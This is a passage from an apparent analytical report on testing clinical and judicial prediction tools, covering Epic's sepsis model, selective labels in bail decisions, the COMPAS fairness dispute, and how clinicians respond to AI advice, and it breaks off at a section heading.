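Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own documents had put it between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. For 1,000 stays, that works out as follows:

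| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, about 13%. The study reports 12% because slightly fewer than 7% of stays involved sepsis. A hospital that picked 181 patients at random would find about 13 of the 70 cases, so the model was better than chance. But it missed two-thirds of the cases and produced almost seven false alarms for every correct alert. Even with 95% specificity, it would have produced about 47 false alarms for the same 23 correct alerts.

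Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that should come before a hospital uses the model. It also said that the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag many patients. But Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic suggested, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but could not have caught more cases. Epic's point about tuning is more persuasive than its point about the threshold, given what happened next.

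In 2022, Epic released the second version of the model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. It also addressed earlier criticisms, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions at four health systems. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first, and performed better at every site and every threshold. The 2021 figures therefore should not be used to judge the second version. They are still relevant to many hospitals because, according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were using the first version in August 2025.

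### Local data and subgroups

A model that does well on average elsewhere may do poorly at a particular hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients, and more patients with several conditions at once. The second version also did worse at the two specialist referral centres in the 2026 study than at the other two health systems. Before relying on the model, a hospital can test it for a few months without showing staff its alerts, as Mass General Brigham did. Hiding the alerts also prevents them from prompting the cultures and antibiotics that the test counts as evidence of sepsis.

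The hospital also has to decide whether to measure performance per patient or per prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to about 24 for every true one.

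The two counts differ partly because counting by patient ignores false alarms that a sepsis patient set off days earlier. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Counting by patient is reasonable if the score puts someone on a watchlist once, but counting by prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences if the score interrupts her repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

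Subgroup checks often focus on race and sex, and neither the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues nor Tuttle and colleagues found a major problem with either. Age made a much larger difference in the Boston hospitals. With the same threshold for everyone, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of cases but wrongly flagged almost a third of those without sepsis. Only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, so the 35% is imprecise, but a hospital with figures like these should consider different thresholds by age. Performance also varied by ward, and Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, where patients are harder to tell apart because nearly all are very ill.

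### Comparing the system with the staff, and testing again

A sepsis model helps only if it detects cases that the staff would have missed or noticed later. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases in the 2021 study, the model flagged only 183 that clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics. The second version does better. In the cases it detected in the 2026 study, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

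Dutta and colleagues similarly report no significant loss of accuracy when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results for cultures and antibiotics support this, but the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first lactate order. A physician who orders a lactate test may already suspect sepsis, so the model's advantage over an alert physician could be smaller than the other comparisons imply. None of these evaluations shows whether patients do better, which also depends on how clinicians respond to the alerts.

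A test result can go out of date when the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first version of the model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the increase was probably justified because the remaining patients were sicker, but nurses still had more alerts to answer. A new software version, a different laboratory or a change in who receives the alerts is also a reason to test again.

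*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a federal brief on a 2024 survey, reports that 82% of American hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. It also reports that 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias. About half of hospitals answered, and the survey did not establish how good the evaluations were. Hospitals still need to test their models even if their use of AI is certified. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, now offers such certification, but Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the programme does not validate individual tools.

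### Language models on clinical cases

A hospital that wants to use a language model has to test it separately for each task. Exam questions are the weakest evidence of competence. By 2024, the best models answered more than 90% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, but these questions supply the relevant facts and guarantee that one of the listed answers is right.

Written cases can be more demanding. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft adapted 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine so that participants had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft's system diagnosed up to 85.5% of cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, as they normally would with a case this hard. The journal also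 publishes such cases because they are unusual, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would diagnose common illnesses such as pneumonia.

The strongest comparison of AI with physicians uses real patient records. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, a preprint expanded in 2025, Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on fewer than 80 randomly chosen patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians read the same text from each patient's record, and other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. With only the information available at triage, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about two-thirds of cases, and the two physicians did so in about half.

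Testing o1 on real patient records gives better evidence than testing it on written cases, because real records are untidy and incomplete. It still doesn't test patient care, since nobody acted on the diagnoses and a nurse had already decided what to ask the patient and what to write down. The physicians in the study also worked from text alone, without seeing the patient. Newer models may well do better than o1, but a hospital that wants to use one for triage still needs to know how often it misses an emergency among the hospital's own patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues for such local testing in general. Studies of language models in actual care mostly measure how clinicians perform with the model, so they don't show how competent the model is alone.

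### Why court scores are harder to test

Courts never see whether the people they detain would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

Suppose a tool gives 100 defendants the same score. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 (20%) miss court. She detains the other 40 partly because of things the tool does not record, such as how they behaved at the hearing. If she judged them well, perhaps 20 of the 40 would have missed court, and the true rate for all 100 is 32%. If her impressions did not help her predict who would miss court, about 8 would have, and the true rate is 20%. The court's records would be the same in both cases, so without further assumptions they show only that the true rate is between 12% and 52%.

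*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring judges' private information leads to misleading evaluations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a further complication with money bail. When a judge sets an amount, whether anyone sees the outcome depends on whether the defendant can pay it.

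The best-known workaround uses differences between judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that it works only when courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so that each judge sees similar defendants, and when some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 14 miss court. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the algorithm choose 10 more to detain. If 6 of those 10 had missed court, the remaining 80 include 12 who did. The algorithm would then release as many people as the strict judge, but two fewer would miss court.

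Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), with several hundred thousand cases from New York City. In their simulations, an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed court dates. These figures also depend on estimates of what detained people would have done if released. The comparison between judges needs fewer assumptions, but it tests only the algorithm's choice of whom to detain beyond those the lenient judge detained. It can't show whether the algorithm would be right to release someone whom every judge detains.

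*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants may not be eligible for bail, so no data on their release exist. It proposes filling the gap with experts' judgments where they consistently agree, which assumes that the experts are right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still needs assumptions to give a single estimate: that the recorded facts account for the judges' choices, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. In a county with three judges and a few hundred cases a year, a test may be able to justify only a range of estimates.

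### The dispute over COMPAS

People can agree on the data and still disagree about whether a score is fair, as they did over COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. In 2016, Larson, Mattu, Kirchner and Angwin of the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

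Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct and came from the same data. This was possible because recorded reoffending was more common among black defendants, at about 51% compared with 39% among white defendants.

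In the invented example below, the tool is used on two groups. In both, it flags 60% of the people who are later rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. The groups differ only in how many people are rearrested overall.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 20 | 8 |
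| False alarms among people not rearrested | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general rule in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group who are rearrested, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR is the share of people not rearrested whom the tool flags, then

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity.

If PPV and sensitivity are the same in both groups but *p* is not, FPR must differ unless the tool's flags are never wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for calibrated scores with several levels. A county could equalise FPR by setting a higher threshold for group A, but then PPV would differ between the groups, or the tool would miss a larger share of one group's cases.

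Better data would not remove this conflict as long as the groups' rates differ, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the false alarm rate. Unfair policing may also explain part of the difference in *p*, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

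COMPAS's overall accuracy in the Broward data was unimpressive. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that its predictions were right about 65% of the time. People recruited online, who saw a short description of each defendant, were right about 62% of the time on average. A formula using only the defendant's age and number of past convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Lin and colleagues (2020) found that algorithms did better than people when participants weren't told after each case whether they had been right. Judges rarely get this feedback either. Neither study tested judges, so a court would still have to compare COMPAS's accuracy with that of its own judges.

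### When nobody agrees on the right answer

A missed court date is an observable event, so researchers can check a system's predictions against it. They have no such event to use when judges disagree about whether a conviction should stand or how severe a sentence should be, so they have to compare the system's answers with something else, such as precedent, expert graders' assessments or other judges' decisions.

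In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, although the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the effect of sympathy on them as marginal. A Washington Post comment reproduced by the law school suggests that the result shows the judges to be either fallible or wiser than the AI.

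People who think judges should apply rules strictly will regard GPT-4o as the more competent judge in this experiment, while those who think the law leaves room for mercy will prefer the humans. The experiment measures the difference accurately, but it can't show which approach is better. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a problem about which state's law governed a road accident. GPT-5 reached the result they considered legally correct every time, while the federal judges in an earlier experiment did so about half the time. This is stronger evidence of competence because the problem comes closer to having a right answer, but it applies only to the task of applying a stated rule to settled facts.

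Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, study the same tension between rules and justice on a larger scale. They compare three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. These experiments also use short invented cases, which usually leave no doubt about which witness to believe, a question that takes up much of a trial judge's time.

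Expert graders can assess reasoning as well as results. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models' answers averaged 72% for factual correctness but under 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners noticed that the best models, particularly GPT-4.1, produced documents that could look professional to a non-expert. Newer models may reason better, but a court should not judge them by how their drafts read. The study also tested a language model as a grader and concluded that it could not be trusted in that role.

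A court can still test the parts of a task that have right answers. If it wants a tool to summarise cases, it can check whether the cited authorities exist, whether the dates are right, and whether the summary leaves out a witness. It can also change a detail that should make no difference, such as the defendant's name, and see whether the draft changes. A tool that fails these tests is unfit, but passing them does not make it fit to propose criminal sentences, because a tool that was consistently far too harsh would also pass.

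## How clinicians respond to AI recommendations

A system that does well in tests helps patients only if clinicians follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. But on hospital wards they dismiss most alerts, including some that could have prevented harm, and in experiments they often accept advice that researchers have deliberately made wrong.

### Drug alerts

The longest record of how clinicians respond to computer recommendations comes from drug alerts, which use much simpler software than today's AI. When a physician orders a drug, the hospital's ordering system checks the order against the patient's allergies, age, kidney function and other drugs, and warns of any conflict. The physician can change the order or override the warning, usually by picking a reason from a menu. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al.,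 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that physicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) found almost the same range in 23 studies. Little seems to have changed since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that physicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions.

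A high override rate may only mean that the alerts are bad, so researchers also have pharmacists or physicians check patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) did this for three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*. Physicians there overrode 73.3% of the warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, though Poly and colleagues list a rate of 46.2% for the same study. About 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. Becker's Hospital Review reports that only 2.2% of the overrides of kidney-related advice were appropriate. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports a similar pattern in outpatient clinics, with 12%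 of overrides appropriate for kidney-related advice and 92% for allergy warnings.

Whether physicians should take kidney alerts more seriously depends on the software. EHRIntelligence describes an analysis of a commercial system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where physicians overrode every one of about 42,000 kidney alerts in 2017 and 2018. Reviewers judged only 12.5% of the alerts recommending a change of dose to be appropriate, and they approved of 90.5% of the overrides. Since dismissing kidney alerts was nearly always a mistake in the other study, a hospital manager can't tell from the override rate alone whether physicians are right to dismiss them.

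The best evidence on harm comes from intensive care. Adrian Wong and colleagues examined 2,448 overridden alerts, and reviewers judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed 2.7% of the appropriate overrides and 16.5% of the inappropriate ones. For every 1,000 overrides, that is about 22 such injuries after the 816 appropriate overrides and 30 after the other 184. The inappropriate overrides were therefore fewer than a fifth of the total but preceded more than half of the injuries. The study did not randomly assign anyone to follow the alerts, so some of those injuries might have happened anyway.

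### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many of them, is a predictable result of a low positive predictive value. Suppose a physician gets 40 alerts in a shift and 4 of them should change what she does. If she needs 30 seconds to read and check each alert, she spends 20 minutes to find those 4. Dismissing an alert takes two seconds and is the right response nine times out of ten. Even a careful physician can start dismissing alerts unread, and then she misses the 4 useful ones as well.

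If the hospital switched off 30 of the 36 useless alerts, she could read the remaining 10 in five minutes. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with the kinds of alert that physicians usually override for good reason, such as those for duplicate drugs and allergies. This is sensible for duplicate drugs but riskier for allergies, because the few overrides that reviewers consider wrong may include one that leads to a fatal reaction. A hospital therefore has to consider how severe the missed cases are as well as how rare. Fear of liability also makes hospitals more willing to add alerts than to remove them.

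Some overrides have causes other than fatigue. Physicians commonly give reasons such as "will monitor" or that the patient has tolerated the drug before, and the software often did not take that earlier tolerance into account. But the selected reason may not be the real one, since a physician in a hurry may just click whichever is nearest the cursor.

### Good advice that clinicians don't follow

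A trial in Kenya suggests that false alarms are not the whole problem, because clinicians can disregard even advice that is nearly always sound. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, analysed what the officer typed into the patient's record and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Red marked critical concerns, but the officer was free to ignore any signal.

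A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified. These judgments may be somewhat harsh, because the panel had not met the patients and an officer might have had a reason she didn't record. Even so, the officers left a lot of good advice unused, and a low positive predictive value can't explain why.

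The tool improved the officers' notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, but did not clearly improve outcomes for the 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

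In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimated probability of each disease. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the system's predictions had high confidence and fell when they had low confidence.

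Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the system too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two readings as independent, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds, sees a shadow, and puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1. The system also gives 4 to 1. If the two had separate evidence, she should multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if the system responded to the same shadow in the same way, its agreement adds almost nothing, and she should stay near 4 to 1, or 80%. Multiplying the odds anyway is the double counting that Raz warned about, and it makes her too confident when the system agrees with her. When the system disagrees, giving it too little weight makes her too slow to change her mind.

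### Wrong advice that clinicians follow

The radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) made the opposite mistake. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

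| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The result probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic, since no patient was at risk and the radiologists had reason to trust the system after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row. The very experienced group was also small. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, warn against assuming that experience always protects people, because in one study, experienced pilots were more likely to overlook a problem that the automation had failed to flag.

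Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. A physician shows the weak form if she approves a suggested antibiotic without opening the allergy list, and the strong form if she sees a relevant allergy on the list but decides that the software must be right. More time or a better screen layout might help the first physician but would do little for the second, who needs a more accurate idea of how often the software is wrong.

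Clinicians are also bad at recognizing when AI has biased their judgment. *Automation complacency*, a review by Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), describes a 2023 crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were associated with misleading AI output. In interviews, all of the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital therefore can't rely on physicians' own accounts to establish that they exercise independent judgment.

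Different tasks may explain why radiologists underused AI advice in Agarwal's experiment and overused it in Dratsch's. In Agarwal's, they received a probability and had to combine it with their own estimate. In Dratsch's, they received a finished answer on the same scale as the one they had to give, which is easier to adopt. People also tend to avoid software after seeing it make a mistake.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

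A physician using AI may be less accurate than the AI alone, even if the AI improves the physician's accuracy. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 alongside their usual sources. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The researchers had carefully written the prompt for the test of GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had no training in using the model.

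Later trials were more encouraging. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a 2025 trial by the same group, tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and follow-up. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the model designed to compare its reasoning with the clinician's and point out differences. Clinicians scored about 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The AI alone scored about 90%. A better design can therefore recover much of the benefit that physicians missed in 2024, but clinicians still did not improve on the AI's accuracy on written cases.

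TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports that in a study by Brodeur and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9 points higher on treatment cases than physicians who used GPT-4. GPT-4, an older model, scored about as badly alone as the physicians did with it, so the gap isn't evidence that physicians make AI perform worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but modestly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved current language models. A newer analysis of 52 studies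 of clinicians found a similar pattern. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working alone.

Part of the explanation is that as a system makes fewer errors, a larger share of a physician's overrides are mistaken, even if her skill stays the same. Suppose she corrects half of the system's errors but also wrongly overrides 4% of its correct answers. If the system is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 100 errors but wrongly overrides 32 of the 800 correct answers, so she prevents 68 errors overall. If a better system is wrong in only 50 cases, she corrects 25 errors but wrongly overrides 38 of the 950 correct answers, so she adds 13 errors overall.

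A physician could avoid this by overriding the AI only when she has evidence it lacks, such as something she found at the bedside. Experiments with written cases rule that out because the physician and the AI get the same text, so they test physicians on the part of the job where physicians have the least to add. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, although a physician who changes 38 correct answers about cough medicine to wrong ones and catches 25 missed heart attacks has done her patients far more good than harm.

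### Loss of skill

A physician can catch an AI system's errors only while she can still do the task herself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), is the best-known evidence that regular use of AI may weaken that ability. During a colonoscopy, the physician looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced the tool, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

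A drop of six percentage points is large, and missed adenomas matter. But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so the later group may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also doing many more colonoscopies by then, and tired physicians find fewer adenomas. Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate in the later period was about 25%, below the earlier unaided rate. Lost skill could explain this if the physicians had come to rely on the tool, but so could a change in patients or workload. The physicians were all experienced, so the study does not show how AI affects trainees, who might never acquire the skill. A firmer test would randomly assign physicians to several months with or without AI and then have all of them work without it.

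### The argument for AI alone

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by the health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla. It argues that autonomous AI will provide better care than physicians who use AI. It says language models already match or outperform physicians at taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Where AI alone is better than a physician alone, the article expects the physician's involvement to make the result worse. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that Emanuel and his co-authors predict superior autonomous AI will "likely be ready" for some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030. Loss of skill strengthens their case, because it would make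 physicians worse at supervising AI as the AI improved.

Two of the four have money at stake. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, notes that Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and that his son Neal runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI to treat patients. These interests are a good reason to look closely at the studies they chose, but the argument could still be right. The physician Vinay Prasad, who discusses the conflicts, considers its central claim entirely possible.

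Many of those studies are simulations. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists among them tests of AMIE, a Google system that took histories from actors playing patients, and of an AI "diagnostic orchestrator". John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that several of the studies were simulated or unblinded, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim "unproven" for the same reason. Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics, but says the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment discourages such tests.

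Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, more usefully objects that doing better on measurable steps of care, such as following guidelines, often fails to make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. His general point is right, but the trial is weak evidence against Emanuel. It tested clinicians using AI, with no group treated by AI alone, and the clinicians fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts. Emanuel could cite it as a case of clinicians not following good advice.

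Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that physicians sometimes make the result worse when someone has already assembled the facts of a case. He doubts that AI can yet obtain those facts from patients, who usually don't know which of their symptoms matter. He cites an Oxford study in which members of the public who consulted a language model about a medical scenario reached worse diagnoses than the model did from the written case. In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that these people were relaying somebody else's symptoms. One of them changed "the worst headache" of the patient's life to a "bad headache", a mistake the patient would be less likely to make.

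Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely most on a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits to an online urgent care service. The AI questioned the patient by chat and recommended treatment, and a physician who had access to its recommendations then saw the patient. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' decisions as optimal in 67%. Studying real visits is a considerable advance on using written cases. But nobody recorded whether the physicians had looked at the AI's recommendations, so the study can't show that physicians who use AI do worse than AI alone. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that the complaints were simple, that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and that the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases.

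Emanuel and his colleagues are probably right about the direction of change for well-defined questions that can be answered from text, and newer models have since surpassed those used in most of the experiments. However, Emanuel and his colleagues have not shown that patients would be healthier. Showing that would require a trial that randomly assigned patients to AI alone or to a physician who actually used the same AI, then tracked their health.

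### Changes to the interface and training

The most popular remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* on 199 people recruited online, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. Participants accepted wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the AI's answer or click to see it than when they were given explanations, but they liked these designs less.

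The benefit of deciding first is less clear with clinical images. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom had to give a provisional reading before they saw the AI's. Those who did agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Deciding first seems to make people keep their own view. This helps if they tend to accept too much advice, but does harm if they already ignore good advice, as the officers in Kenya did. A hospital should find out which mistake its staff make before it adds the step. The first reading also leaves a record of when the AI changed a decision, as a judge's provisional sentence does.

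Explaining AI recommendations has helped less than hoped. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran the experiment cited in California's debate over AB 1979. The 457 clinicians had help from a biased model, and some also saw highlights on the X-ray marking the areas that had influenced it. In many cases the highlights should have revealed that the model was relying on the wrong thing. Clinicians who saw them were 64% accurate, not significantly better than the 62% of those who did not. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from explanations across 106 experiments. These results cast doubt on the assumption behind the FDA's exemption, that a clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation will be able to judge it. The highlights were a crude form of explanation, though, and a plain list of the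 patient information the software lacked might do better.

General training in AI does not seem to be enough either. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed about 20 hours of training on language models. Physicians who received advice with errors inserted in three of six cases averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those who received the advice without these errors.

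Coaching clinicians on how they use a tool looks more promising. Before the Kenyan trial, the same network of clinics tested AI Consult in nearly 40,000 visits, and Devex reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Managers appointed colleagues to encourage its use and tracked how often officers finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. That share fell from over a third of visits to about a fifth. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. The size of the earlier improvement is uncertain, because reviewers counted the errors from records and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, helped run that study.

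Software can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. Janhonen and colleagues report that suppressing the AI's output reduced errors in the crossover study. They also describe a recommendation, from research on heart tracings, to show several possible diagnoses instead of one, so that a wrong first suggestion would be less likely to end the physician's search. Jovchevski and colleagues propose software that questions the user's decision or presents reasons to doubt the recommendation. These prompts would take time, and a physician who saw them 40 times a shift would probably learn to click through them too.

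## How judges and correctional officers respond to risk scores

Most of the studies of clinicians could compare each decision with a diagnosis that experts had agreed on. When a judge departs from a risk score, it is harder to tell whether she was wrong. She may doubt the forecast, accept it but reject the policy that turns it into advice, or care about something that neither takes into account.

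### From the facts to a recommendation

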